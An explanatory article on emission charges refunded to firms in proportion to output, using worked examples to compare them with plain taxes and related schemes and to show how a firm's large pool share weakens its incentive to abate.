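# Refunding emission charges in proportion to output, and how a few large firms respond

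## How a refunded emission charge works

Under a refunded emission charge, firms pay a regulator for every unit of pollution they emit. The regulator keeps enough to cover its running costs and returns the rest to the same firms in proportion to their output. A company that generates a tenth of the electricity in such a scheme gets a tenth of the refund, however much it paid in. The scheme therefore transfers money from firms that emit a lot per unit of output to firms that emit little.

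### Putting a price on emissions

Smoke from a factory harms people who neither own the factory nor buy from it. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Because the owners do not pay it, the factory emits more than it would if they did. Since the work of the British economist Arthur Pigou in the first half of the twentieth century, the standard remedy has been to put a price on emissions. If each extra tonne does 50 euros' worth of harm, a tax of 50 euros a tonne makes the owners pay for that harm.

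A firm's emissions equal its output times its emission intensity, or emissions per unit of output (Fischer 2001, *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*). A factory that makes 100 units at an intensity of 4 emits 400. It can cut this to 300 by lowering its intensity to 3 or by making only 75 units. Abatement is costly action that lowers emissions, and in this literature it mostly means lowering intensity, for example with a better burner or a cleaner fuel.

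A plain emission tax, one whose revenue the government does not return to the firms that pay it, works on both numbers. Take an invented firm that can make its product at four levels of intensity and pays a tax of 1 per unit of emissions:

| Intensity | Cost of making one unit | Tax on that unit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10.0 | 4 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 3 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 2 | 13.6 |
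| 1 | 14.0 | 1 | 15.0 |

The firm settles on an intensity of 3. Moving from 4 to 3 adds 0.4 to the cost of a unit and saves 1 in tax, but moving from 3 to 2 would add 1.2 and also save 1. At a tax of 2, the firm would take that step as well. In general, a firm cuts emissions until its marginal abatement cost, the cost of removing one more unit of emissions, equals the tax. Every firm faces the same tax, so all firms stop at the same marginal cost, and the cuts happen where they are cheapest.

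The cost of a unit rises from 10 to 13.4, so the price goes up and output falls as customers buy less. On Pigou's reasoning, this is the right result. If a unit of emissions does harm worth 1, each unit of the product costs society 13.4, and buyers who value it at less than that should go without.

Prices on emissions are now common, at least for greenhouse gases. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) counts 87 policies that cover nearly 30% of global emissions and raised more than $107 billion for public budgets in 2025. With sums this large, who gets the money matters a good deal to the firms that pay.

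### The refund rule

Like an ordinary emission charge, a refunded charge puts a price on emissions, but the revenue goes back to the firms that pay the charge. These firms form the refund pool. Each firm's pool share is its fraction of the pool's total output, and the firm receives that fraction of the revenue.

Write *t* for the charge per unit of emissions, *q* for a firm's output and *μ* for its intensity. The firm emits *μ* × *q* and pays *t* × *μ* × *q*. If the pool as a whole emits *E* and produces *Q*, the revenue is *t* × *E*, and the firm gets back *t* × *E* × (*q*/*Q*). But *E*/*Q* is just the average intensity of the pool, *μ̄*, so the refund comes to *t* × *μ̄* × *q*. Subtracting it from the payment leaves

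**net payment = *t* × (*μ* − *μ̄*) × *q***

or the charge, times the gap between the firm's intensity and the pool's average, times the firm's output. The average here weights each firm by how much it produces.

Suppose three firms make 100 units each, with intensities of 2, 4 and 6, and the charge is 1:

| Firm | Output | Intensity | Charge paid | Refund | Net payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
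| A | 100 | 2 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 6 | 600 | 400 | +200 |
| Pool | 300 | 4 (average) | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |

The three refunds are equal because the three outputs are equal. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, get the same result by dividing a firm's share of the pool's output by its share of the pool's emissions. A firm gains from the scheme if this ratio is above 1 and makes a net payment if it is below 1. Firm A makes a third of the output with a sixth of the emissions, so its ratio is 2, while firm C's is two-thirds.

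Firm B's net payment is zero, but it still has a reason to abate. If it cut its emission intensity to 3, it would pay 100 less in charges and its refund would shrink by less than 100, so it would become a net recipient.

Which firms pay, and how much, also depends on which firms the regulator includes in the pool. If a fourth firm joins with an output of 100 and no emissions, the average intensity drops from 4 to 3. A's net receipt falls from 200 to 100, B now pays 100, C pays 300, and the newcomer collects 300 without having abated anything.

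Refunding by output also requires a common unit of output, which Sterner and Höglund list among the scheme's limits. Tonnes of cement from different plants are easy to add up, but it is harder to add a paper mill's output to a power station's. Sweden, which has refunded a charge on nitrogen oxides since 1992, avoids this problem by measuring the useful energy each plant produces.

### Why governments give the money back

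Governments usually refund the revenue to make a high charge acceptable to industry. Sterner and Höglund argue that firms resist plain taxes because they pay for abatement and then pay again for the emissions that remain. For the firm in the first table, at an output of 100 units, abatement costs 40 and the tax on the remaining emissions comes to 300. Firms warn that such a bill will make them move away or close. Tax payments also tend to be highest in the first couple of years, when firms are buying new equipment. A government may then drop the charge or set it too low to have much effect. If it refunds the revenue instead, a firm of average intensity gets the 300 back and bears only the 40 for abatement.

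A refund can also divide the firms that would otherwise oppose a charge. In the three-firm example, doubling the charge would double what firm A receives, at least until the other firms cut their emissions. *The Political Economy of Refunded Emissions Payment Programs*, a theoretical study of lobbying over these schemes, concludes that relatively clean firms may press for a higher charge. They become less keen if they doubt that their claim to the accumulated money is secure.

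The strength of the political argument for refunding is harder to judge. Fischer observes that governments tend not to use environmental revenue to lower other taxes, and that they come under "tremendous political pressure" to spend it on the affected industry. A second paper, Fischer's *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues* (2003), notes that refunding has been credited with making a significant charge palatable, but it relies on earlier work by Sterner and Höglund, so the two sources are not independent evidence. Still, a charge that costs the average firm nothing beyond its abatement should be easier to pass than one that costs it several times as much.

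Refunds also help when a regulator can charge only some producers, for example because measuring equipment is too expensive for small plants or because competitors operate across a border. A plain tax on the covered producers would encourage leakage, the shift of production and its emissions to firms outside the scheme. A refund reduces leakage by lowering the cost of producing inside the scheme.

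One objection to refunding is that it departs from the principle that the polluter pays. Sterner and Höglund explain this in terms of who owns the environment. Under a plain tax, society owns it and polluters pay for every use they make of it. Under a refunded charge, polluters as a group may use it for free as long as they keep it in acceptable condition, so they pay for abatement but not for the remaining pollution. Sterner and Höglund concede this but reply that ordinary emission standards also depart from the principle.

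### Two related schemes

A regulator can create similar incentives without collecting and refunding a charge. One way is a tradable performance standard, which sets an average emission intensity and lets cleaner firms sell credits to dirtier ones. Another is to fix total emissions and give firms free tradable permits in proportion to their output.

In both schemes a firm's net bill has the same form as the refund formula. The market price of a credit or permit takes the place of *t*, and the standard, or the number of free permits per unit of output, takes the place of the pool's average. Fischer accordingly treats all three as versions of a single policy, a price on emissions joined to a payment for output. They differ in what the regulator fixes and what it leaves to the market:

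| Scheme | The regulator fixes | Firms' choices determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunded charge | Price of emissions | Average intensity and total emissions |
| Tradable performance standard | Average intensity | Credit price and total emissions |
| Permits allocated by output | Total emissions | Permit price and average intensity |

If demand for the product grows sharply, total emissions rise under a refunded charge or a performance standard, whereas a fixed number of permits caps emissions, so the permit price rises instead.

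Tradable performance standards are the most visible of the three in current climate policy. Most Canadian provinces apply one to large industrial emitters. The Government of Canada's *Industrial carbon pricing in Canada* describes a version in which a facility pays if its intensity is worse than the standard and earns credits to sell or save if it is better. India is introducing a variant. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), around 740 entities there will have binding intensity targets once the government has issued the rules for all nine sectors, and those that beat their targets will be eligible for credits.

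Real schemes do not always fit one row of the table. China's national carbon market, launched in 2021, allocates allowances per unit of output at benchmark rates that decline over time, according to Jain, Jenarthan and Prado (2026), in *China*. Because the allocation grows with production, the scheme is closer to a performance standard than to a permit market with a fixed total.

### Large pools and small ones

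Each firm in the three-firm example has a pool share of one third. In a pool of 200 equal plants, each would have a share of 0.5%, and no single plant could noticeably change the average intensity or the revenue. Fischer's 2001 analysis assumes a pool of many small firms, each of which treats the refund per unit of output as fixed, but the 2003 paper drops that assumption.

Where only a few firms sell a product, they can usually influence its price as well. Economists often describe such industries with Cournot competition, a model in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' quantities as given. Suppose the market price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Two firms will settle at 30 units each and a price of 40. Neither can gain by changing its output alone. If one firm produced 31 units, the price would fall to 39 and its profit would fall from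 900 to 899. Many small competitors would expand until total output reached 90 and the price fell to 10. A Cournot industry therefore produces too little even before any tax on its emissions, which makes it harder to judge a policy that raises output.

A firm with a large share of the pool does not necessarily have power over the price of its product. Fischer gives the example of a local industry that sells on a broad international market. If the regulator covers only the local producers, each may have a large share of the pool but no influence on the price. The effects of a small pool therefore need to be analyzed separately from its members' market power.

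Refunding the charge in proportion to output raises two issues. First, a firm that produces more gets a larger refund, so the scheme subsidizes production, and output falls less than it would under a plain emission tax. Second, when only a few firms share the refund, each can expect to get back a noticeable part of any extra charge it pays. Both issues would matter as much for a hypothetical charge on the expected harm from frontier AI, levied on the few companies that build the most capable systems, as they do for smoke.

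## Theory with many firms: the refund is a subsidy to output

When a pool has many small firms, each can treat the refund per unit of output as fixed. Fischer's main result follows from this assumption in a few lines.

### Intensity, output and price

Let *c*(*μ*) be the cost of making one unit at intensity *μ*. The cost rises as the intensity falls, and it rises faster the cleaner the firm already is. The firm sells the unit at a price *P*, pays the charge on the unit's emissions and receives a refund of *t* × *μ̄*, so it earns

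**profit per unit = *P* − *c*(*μ*) − *tμ* + *tμ̄***

As under a plain tax, the firm lowers its intensity until the extra cost equals the charge:

**−*c*′(*μ*) = *t***

Here −*c*′(*μ*) is the rate at which the cost of a unit rises as its intensity falls. The refund drops out because the firm cannot change *μ̄*.

The refund does affect how much the firm makes. In a competitive industry with constant unit costs, firms expand as long as they earn something on each unit, and the price falls until they earn nothing. Setting the profit per unit to zero gives

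**_P_ = *c*(*μ*) + *tμ* − *tμ̄***

If the firms are all alike, each has the average intensity and the last two terms cancel. The price then equals *c*(*μ*), so buyers pay for cleaner production but not for the emissions that remain. Under a plain tax they would pay *c*(*μ*) + *tμ*. If the charge equals the harm from a unit of emissions, firms therefore choose the right intensity, but the price is too low. Relative to a plain tax, the refund works as a subsidy of *t* × *μ̄* on each unit of output.

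When firms differ, the subsidy for an extra unit of output can exceed the charge on the emissions it adds. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020), in *Refunding Emission Payments*, point out that a firm may then produce more than it would with no policy. A blast furnace, for example, burns a lot of fuel just to stay hot, so an extra tonne of metal adds little to its emissions but still earns the pool's average refund.

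### A worked example

Suppose that many identical firms sell a product for which demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is total output. A unit costs 20 + (10 − *μ*)²/2 to make, where *μ* is emissions per unit of output, and each unit of emissions causes harm worth 4. With no policy, firms spend nothing on abatement and leave *μ* at 10. The price is 20, output is 80 and emissions are 800.

Welfare here means what buyers gain, plus any revenue the government keeps, minus the harm. Firms just cover their costs, so there are no profits to add. Buyers gain the difference between what each unit is worth to them and what they pay for it, which totals *Q*²/2. Without a policy, this gain is 3,200 and the harm is 800 × 4 = 3,200, so welfare is zero.

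A plain tax of 4 lowers the intensity to 6, where the cost of cutting it further, 10 − *μ*, is 4. A unit then costs 28 to make and carries 24 in tax, so the price rises to 52 and output falls to 48. A refunded charge of 4 also lowers the intensity to 6, but the refund of 24 cancels the charge of 24, so the price rises only to 28 and output is 72.

| Policy | Charge | Intensity | Price | Output | Emissions | Welfare |
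| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 800 | 0 |
| Plain tax | 4 | 6 | 52 | 48 | 288 | 1,152 |
| Refunded charge | 4 | 6 | 28 | 72 | 432 | 864 |
| Higher refunded charge | 5.54 | 4.46 | 35.4 | 64.6 | 288 | 937 |

Cleaner production alone would cut emissions from 800 to 480. Lower output cuts them by a further 192 under the plain tax, but by only 48 under the refunded charge.

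The refund keeps 24 units in production that the plain tax would have eliminated. Each costs society 52, made up of 28 in production costs and 24 in harm. The most valuable of them is worth about 52 to its buyer and the least valuable about 28, so on average society loses 12 on each. That makes 288 in all, which is the gap between 1,152 and 864. (It is a coincidence that emissions under the plain tax are also 288.)

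A regulator that wants emissions of 288 from a refunded charge has to raise it to about 5.54. Welfare rises to 937, which is still 215 less than under the plain tax. About 138 of the shortfall comes from units of output that are worth less to buyers than they cost society. The other 77 arises because firms cut emissions per unit of output too far. They spend 5.54 to remove the last unit of emissions, which would have done harm worth 4.

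It is still worth going above 4. Fischer derives the best charge for a regulator that must refund everything:

**best charge = harm per unit of emissions × (1 + *ε*)**

where *ε* is the percentage by which output rises when intensity rises by 1%. Because buyers pay nothing for the remaining emissions, the charge has to do some extra work, partly by cutting intensity further and partly by making the product more expensive to produce. In the example *ε* is 0.38 and the best charge is 5.53, almost the same as the one that brings emissions to 288, though only by accident of the numbers. The formula looks at a single industry. Fischer adds that in models of the whole economy the best refunded charge can come out above or below the best plain tax.

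The loss from the subsidy depends mostly on how strongly buyers respond to prices. Suppose the demand curve is instead *P* = 420 − 5*Q*, which has the same starting point of 80 units at a price of 20 but makes buyers a fifth as responsive. A refunded charge of 4 then loses 58 relative to the plain tax, instead of 288. If buyers did not respond at all, it would lose nothing. Fischer therefore expects the losses to grow over time, since buyers who cannot do much about a higher price this year may find substitutes within ten years, and a refund that holds the price down gives them less reason to look.

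### Refunding abatement spending instead

A regulator can also make refunds increase with a firm's spending on abatement. Since 2008, a fund run by Norwegian business organizations has collected a charge on nitrogen oxides and used it to help pay for catalytic converters, better engines and similar equipment. Hagem and colleagues compare this kind of refund with one based on output. Their model has many small firms that sell at a given price and can reduce emissions either by buying equipment or by producing less.

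Under a spending refund, a firm that buys abatement equipment both pays less in charges and gets part of the price back. The regulator can therefore reach a given emissions target with a lower charge than the plain tax, whereas an output refund needs a higher one. In the worked example, reducing emissions to 288 requires a charge of about 2.13, and the fund covers about 62% of abatement spending. At a charge of 4 for all three policies, emissions would be 154 with the spending refund, 288 with the plain tax and 432 with the output refund. Norway's fund fits this pattern. Hagem and colleagues report that it charged ships 4 kroner per kilogram, 27% of the tax it replaced.

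The spending refund also subsidizes output. All of the money still goes back to the industry, so in the example the price again settles at the cost of cleaner production. Output is 64.6 and welfare 937, as with the output refund. Hagem and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given cut in emissions, either refund leads to more equipment and more output than the plain tax.

The two refunds have the same effect in the example because doubling both output and abatement spending would exactly double emissions. If emissions less than double, the spending refund leads to lower output than the output refund, which in this model also means higher profits and higher welfare. Hagem and colleagues think this case is more likely. They prove the result only for identical firms and a convenient form of the emissions function, so it is only a weak reason to favour spending refunds.

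Firms will disagree about which refund they prefer. A clean firm can gain from an output refund without changing anything. Under a spending refund, every firm is worse off than with no policy, because the fund never covers the full cost of the equipment and firms still pay for their emissions. Dirty firms tend to favor the spending refund anyway, because they would lose the most from a high charge.

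To refund firms by output, the regulator also has to measure output in a common unit, which Norway lacked for its mix of ships and offshore platforms. A spending refund requires measuring the true cost of abatement, which firms know better than the fund does. They can overstate what equipment costs, or claim for an engine overhaul that they had planned anyway. Building on work by the economist Philippe Bontems, Hagem and colleagues also show that a mixture of the two refunds can often meet both an emissions target and an output target, but the regulator then needs both measurements.

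A third possibility is to pay firms for the emissions they cut. Heimvik (2020), in *Refunded emission payments scheme*, models a fund that charges a firm for each unit it emits and pays it for each unit it cuts from what it would have emitted without a policy. In the worked example this would mean a charge of 2.56 and a payment of 1.44. An extra unit of emissions costs the firm 4, because it pays the charge and loses the payment, so it makes the same choices as under the plain tax. The fund also breaks even, because the charges on 288 units of emissions equal the payments for a cut of 512 units. Amundsen and Heimvik (2024), in *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme*, conclude that a regulator who cannot use a plain tax or a quota should prefer this design.

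They have a good case on efficiency alone. But output falls to 48 and the price rises to 52, which governments that refund by output are trying to avoid. The regulator also has to estimate what each firm would have emitted, which nobody can observe and every firm would like to overstate.

### Leakage

The example so far has no other distortions. Fischer and Fox (2010), in *On the Scope for Output-Based Rebating in Climate Policy*, name three that could justify a subsidy to output: taxes on work, foreign competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, and domestic competitors outside the scheme. The last two cause leakage.

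When a home firm produces one more unit, it may take some sales from a foreign plant and so prevent some foreign emissions. Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten (2024), in *Measures against Carbon Leakage*, work out what this is worth. They assume that home emissions already carry a charge equal to the harm and that the country cares about emissions wherever they occur. Leaving aside any gain from moving world prices in the country's favor,

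**best subsidy per unit = harm per unit of emissions × foreign emissions avoided per extra unit of home output**

The refund formula does not include foreign emissions, so the refund matches the best subsidy only by chance. Suppose that foreign plants in the worked example have an intensity of 10, and that each extra unit made at home displaces half a unit made abroad. Each extra home unit then avoids 5 units of foreign emissions, and the best subsidy is 20, close to the full refund of 24. If each home unit displaces only a tenth of a foreign one, the best subsidy falls to 4, but the refund is still 24. If better technology lets home firms reach an intensity of 3 at the same charge, the refund drops to 12, even though the foreign plants' intensity has not changed.

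Bernard, Fischer and Vielle (2001), in *Is There a Rationale for Rebating Environmental Levies?*, reach a similar view with a model of two polluting industries, only one of which the government can charge for emissions. If the government can tax the other industry's output, it should do so and give no rebate. If it cannot, a rebate may help, depending on whether buyers switch between the two products. In simulations with close substitutes, the best rebate ranged from 81% to 119% of the revenue as the assumed harm increased. When the products were complements, which people tend to use together, the best rebate stayed within 2% of zero, and a compulsory full rebate was worse than none.

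These percentages should not be taken too literally, because they depend on how the model groups the two products with leisure. When Bernard and colleagues changed the grouping, the best rebates became 125% to 149% in the case with more substitution and 12% to 28% in the case with less. The qualitative finding held in a later version with settings that reflect the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market among US states. Using that version, Bernard, Fischer and Fox (2007) conclude in *Is there a rationale for output-based rebating of environmental levies?* that a rebate is justified only if the competing goods are close substitutes with similar emissions.

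Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides may pass this test. Fischer calls it a possibly reasonable case, because the exempt small plants make an identical product, electricity, and demand for it is fairly insensitive to price. A full refund is harder to justify for carbon. In simulations by Böhringer and colleagues, the best output subsidy on its own was positive but below a full refund unless emissions targets were very strict. Energy-intensive industries commonly receive free allowances for about as much as they emit, which amounts to a full refund.

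The main alternative is a border charge, which makes importers pay for the emissions from producing their goods. Full border adjustment also refunds exporters' carbon payments. Fischer and Fox (2009), in *Comparing Policies to Combat Emissions Leakage*, simulated both approaches for energy-intensive industries in the United States, Canada and Europe. Full border adjustment usually reduced global emissions most, though rebates for key manufacturing industries achieved many of the gains. Fischer and Fox advise against rebates for industries that produce energy, where low prices discourage conservation.

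The European Union has charged importers of carbon-intensive goods since January 2026, according to *Carbon tariffs, emissions leakage, and production relocation*, and is phasing out free allowances at the same time. The charge does not yet compensate exporters, whereas an output refund would protect them.

A government can also keep the refund and correct the price by taxing buyers of the product, whether it comes from home or abroad. Böhringer and colleagues study such a tax. In the worked example, a tax of 24 per unit on top of the refunded charge would bring the price back to 52 without putting home producers at a disadvantage. With the tax in place, the best output subsidy is higher.

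### Taxes on work

Income taxes already discourage work because people keep only part of what they earn. A price on emissions makes goods more expensive, so the same pay buys less and work becomes a little less attractive. An output refund holds prices down and avoids some of this damage.

The strength of this argument depends on what the government would otherwise do with the money. Fischer and Fox (2007), in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions*, compare ways of distributing carbon permits. Giving firms a fixed number of free permits does nothing about the problem, while giving them permits in proportion to output reduces it. If the government first divides the permits among industries according to each industry's value added, the result is similar to auctioning the permits and using the proceeds to cut other taxes.

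That fairly strong result does not carry over well to a refunded charge, which returns to each pool whatever its members paid, so an industry's total refund depends on its emissions and not on the value it adds. Fischer describes earlier simulations in which permits divided among industries by their past emissions did worse than free permits in fixed amounts. In the same simulations, a plain tax or an auction that paid for cuts in labor taxes always did better than permits allocated by output. The tax argument therefore works best for a government that would have given the money away anyway. This may be the usual situation, since governments rarely use environmental revenue to lower other taxes.

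### Political acceptance

Both 864 and 937 fall well short of 1,152, but 1,152 is the right benchmark only if the government could pass a plain tax of 4. If industry would block that tax, the benchmark should be the result under whatever plain tax could pass.

In the worked example, a plain tax of about 2 produces the same welfare as the best refunded charge, which is 5.5. A plain tax of about 1.8 matches a refunded charge of 4. The refund is therefore the better choice if a plain tax could not politically be set above roughly half of the harm but a refunded charge of 5.5 could be adopted. The break-even tax would change if demand were flatter or steeper. A government that cares more about emissions than about this measure of welfare would prefer the refund even to a somewhat higher plain tax, because a plain tax of 2 leaves emissions at almost 500.

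*The Political Economy of Refunded Emissions Payment Programs* gives theoretical reasons to expect that a refund makes some difference to what emission charge can pass. In its model, a group of clean firms and a group of dirty firms each offer contributions to a government that cares about both contributions and public welfare. Both groups lobby against the charge if the revenue goes to the general population, but their combined resistance weakens if it goes back to the firms. The larger the share of the revenue that firms can count on getting back, the higher the charge that results from this bargaining and the lower the emissions.

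The model simplifies by assuming that consumers have no lobby, that the world market sets the price of the product, and that each firm is too small to affect the refund. The result that secure refunds lead to a higher charge holds only as long as a higher charge brings in more revenue. In the worked example, firms emit less as the charge rises, so revenue peaks at a charge of a little over 4 and is already falling at 5.5. Lobbying by clean firms might help a government introduce a charge but fade before the charge reaches its best level.

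I still think political acceptance is the best of these defences, at least for an industry without much leakage. It only requires the subsidy to be better than the realistic alternative, even if the subsidy is not good policy in itself.

### What determines the size of the subsidy

Fischer's main objection applies even where there is a good reason to support output. A full refund pays *t* × *μ̄* per unit, which depends on the charge and on the emissions that remain after abatement. The amount is unrelated to how much production would move abroad or how heavily the government taxes labor.

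The refund can fall as the charge rises. In the worked example it is *t* × (10 − *t*) per unit, so it drops from 24 at a charge of 4 to 16 at a charge of 8. Over the same range the cost of abatement rises from 8 to 32 per unit, so firms get less support just as their disadvantage against foreign competitors becomes serious.

The subsidy also depends on which firms are in the pool, so a firm can gain by joining or leaving. A firm that is dirtier than average would pay up to *t* × (*μ* − *μ̄*) per unit of output to stay out, and a cleaner one would pay up to *t* × (*μ̄* − *μ*) to get in. Fischer gives examples of both. After Sweden set its threshold at 50 gigawatt-hours a year, several plants kept boilers running at 48 or 49. When the United States used a tradable performance standard to phase lead out of gasoline in the 1980s, small companies began diluting leaded gasoline with alcohol to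 earn credits. By the end of 1985, about 600 of these blenders had joined a system designed for fewer than 200 refineries.

Entry of this kind does less harm to a refunded charge than to a performance standard. Suppose that, in the worked example, firms that have no emissions and sell a different product come to make up half of the pool's output. The average intensity halves, so the refund drops from 24 to 12. The price of the original product rises to 40 and its output falls to 60, which is closer to the result of the plain tax. The original firms still face the same charge. Under a performance standard, the newcomers would add credits to the market, the price of credits would fall and the original firms would abate less.

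Fischer concludes that a government with a good reason to subsidize output should do so separately from its environmental policy. One way is a fixed rebate, a payment per unit of output that the regulator sets in advance. In the leakage case above, where each home unit displaces half a foreign one, the regulator could pay 20 per unit regardless of how much revenue the charge raised. The same reasoning applies to market power, another common defence of output subsidies, but analysing market power requires a model with few firms.

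A fixed rebate has its own drawbacks. The regulator must know how large the problem is, and the charge may bring in more or less than the rebate costs, so the scheme no longer automatically pays for itself. Firms can also lobby over the rate. With a full refund, they can argue about who belongs in the pool and how to measure output, but once those are settled, the rate is total charge revenue divided by total output.

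## Theory with few firms: each gets part of its own charge back

In a pool of many small firms, a refund and a fixed rebate of the same size give every firm the same incentives. This stops being true once a firm makes a noticeable part of the pool's output, because its own choices then change the revenue it later shares. Fischer worked out the consequences in the 2003 paper on market power and published a revised version in *Resource and Energy Economics* in 2011.

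### The effective charge

In the earlier example, a pool of three firms make 100 units each at intensities of 2, 4 and 6 and pay a charge of 1. If firm B lowers its intensity from 4 to 3, its charge payment falls from 400 to 300. But the pool's revenue also falls, from 1,200 to 1,100, so each firm's refund drops from 400 to about 367. B therefore saves 100 in charges but loses about 33 of its refund, so it keeps about 67 of the saving.

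The 67 comes from firms A and C, whose refunds also drop by 33 each. The regulator pays out everything it collects, so when one firm's net payment falls, the other firms' combined net payments rise by the same amount.

More generally, write *h* for a firm's pool share. If the firm raises its intensity by a small amount, it pays *t* times that amount more on each unit it makes. The pool's average intensity rises too, but only by a fraction *h* of the firm's own increase, so the firm gets back *t* × *h* for every *t* it pays. That leaves

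**effective charge = *t* × (1 − *h*)**

and the firm stops abating when

**−*c*′(*μ*) = *t* × (1 − *h*)**

The missing *t* × *h* is the share effect. A firm with a quarter of the pool's output faces three-quarters of the charge, and a firm with half the output faces half the charge. A firm alone in its pool gets all its money back and has no reason to abate, however high the charge. With 200 equal firms, the effective charge is 99.5% of the nominal one, so the result is almost the same as in the many-firm theory.

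Sterner and Höglund derived the same factor three years before Fischer's paper. They did not pursue it because, when shares are small, its effect is small compared with the uncertainty about what abatement costs and how much damage pollution does. Hagem and colleagues also assume that all shares are too small to matter, so their comparison of output refunds with spending refunds does not directly apply to a pool of three or four firms.

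The relevant share is the combined share of all plants where the same decision-maker controls abatement. A company that owns ten plants with 3% of the pool each should count its share as 30%, because cutting emissions at one plant reduces the refund at all ten.

### The cost of producing more

A firm's share of the pool also changes what it pays or receives for expanding. Suppose firm C, with an intensity of 6, makes a 101st unit. It pays a charge of 6 and gets a refund of about 4 on that unit. With a fixed rebate of 4, the unit would cost C a net 2. Under the refunded charge, the extra unit also raises the pool's average intensity slightly, because C is dirtier than average. C therefore collects about 0.67 more in refunds on its other 100 units, which brings the net cost down to 1.33.

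For a clean firm the same effect works in the other direction. If firm A, with an intensity of 2, makes an extra unit, it gains 1.33 instead of 2, because it pulls down the average and with it the refund on its other 100 units. In general,

**net charge on an extra unit of output = *t* × (*μ* − *μ̄*) × (1 − *h*)**

The gap *μ* − *μ̄* determines whether the firm pays or receives, and the factor 1 − *h* shrinks the amount. If all firms in the pool are identical, the gap and the net charge are both zero, whatever the firms' shares. The share effect then works only through intensity.

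The formula combines two payments. Each extra unit of emissions costs the firm *t* × (1 − *h*), and each extra unit of output, with the firm's total emissions held constant, earns it *t* × *μ̄* × (1 − *h*). Splitting the formula in this way shows how the refunded charge differs from its close relatives when firms are large:

| Scheme | Cost of one more unit of emissions | Payment for one more unit of output |
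| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge with a fixed rebate | *t* | rebate |
| Tradable performance standard | credit price | credit price × standard |
| Permits allocated by output | permit price | permit price × *μ̄* × (1 − *h*) |
| Refunded charge | *t* × (1 − *h*) | *t* × *μ̄* × (1 − *h*) |

When a regulator allocates permits by output, a firm that emits more does not create more permits, so there is no share effect on abatement. But a firm that produces more reduces the number of permits per unit of output for every firm, including itself. Fischer (2002), in *Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition*, therefore finds that these permits subsidize output less than a fixed rebate does. Sterner and Höglund also apply the factor 1 − *h* to abatement under these permits, which would be right only if the total number of permits rose with emissions.

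The table assumes that no firm can influence the price of credits or permits. Fischer admits that this assumption may not be harmless. It is hard to believe in a market with four participants, so for a small pool the fixed rebate is a better benchmark than a performance standard.

### Firms of different sizes

The largest firm in a pool has the weakest reason to abate. Suppose that four firms make 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the pool's output, that the charge is 4, and that all four have the abatement costs of the worked example, where a unit costs 20 + (10 − *μ*)²/2 to make:

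| Pool share | Effective charge | Intensity | Abatement cost per unit of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2.4 | 7.6 | 2.88 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 7.2 | 3.92 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.12 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.48 |

The largest firm ends up dirtiest, even though all four use the same technology. Under a plain tax or a fixed rebate, each would cut emissions until its marginal abatement cost reached 4. Here the largest firm could remove another unit of emissions for 2.4, while the smallest spends 3.6 on the last unit it removes. Moving one unit of abatement from the smallest firm to the largest would save 1.2 without changing total emissions, but neither firm has a reason to do so.

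To summarize the incentive in the whole pool, weight each firm's effective charge by its share and add them up. Each firm contributes *h* × *t* × (1 − *h*), or *t* × (*h* − *h*²). The shares sum to one, so the total is

**average effective charge = *t* × (1 − sum of squared pool shares)**

In the example, the squared shares sum to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the average effective charge is 2.8. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure industry concentration. For *n* equal firms it equals 1/*n*, the lowest value possible for *n* firms. Four equal firms would face an average effective charge of 3, so the uneven shares weaken the incentive a little further.

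Marginal abatement cost in the worked example is a straight line, so the average intensity is 10 minus the average effective charge, or 7.2. With other cost functions, the formula still gives the exact average charge but only an approximate average intensity.

The uneven effort also wastes money. The four firms spend an average of 4.00 per unit of output to reach an average intensity of 7.2. If each had chosen 7.2, they would have spent 3.92, so the waste is only about 2%. The waste grows when one firm dominates. With shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the firms spend 33% more than they need to reach their average intensity. Even then, the weak incentive is probably the bigger problem, since the average effective charge is 1.92, less than half the nominal 4.

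A higher charge can make up for the weak average incentive, but it does not even out the firms' efforts. If the shares stay the same, doubling the charge doubles every firm's effective charge, so the smallest firm in the table still faces an effective charge 50% higher than the largest firm's.

### Pool share and market power

These results hold even when firms cannot influence the price of what they sell, as in a local industry that sells on a broad international market.

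Conversely, a firm can have few competitors but a small share of the pool. Sweden's scheme covers several industries, from food and paper to waste incineration, and some of them may not be very competitive. But Fischer reports that no producer had more than about 2% of the pool, and so does not expect the share effect to matter much there.

Suppose the scheme covers a single industry, and that the worked example now has four equal firms in Cournot competition, with demand still *P* = 100 − *Q*. With linear demand and constant unit costs, they produce four-fifths of what a competitive industry with the same costs would, so without any policy they make 64 units instead of 80.

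If the regulator sets a charge of 4 and a fixed rebate of 24 per unit of output, the intensity is 6 and a unit costs 28 to make, as in the industry with many firms. The rebate again equals the charge paid on each unit. The four firms make 57.6 units, compared with 72 in the competitive industry.

If the regulator refunds the charge instead, each firm's effective charge is 3. Emissions are 7 per unit of output, and a unit costs 24.5 to make. The charge and the refund are both 28 per unit, so they again cancel. Output is four-fifths of 75.5, or 60.4.

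| Policy | Intensity | Production cost per unit | Price | Output | Emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 20 | 36 | 64 | 640 |
| Charge of 4, fixed rebate | 6 | 28 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 345.6 |
| Charge of 4, refunded | 7 | 24.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 422.8 |

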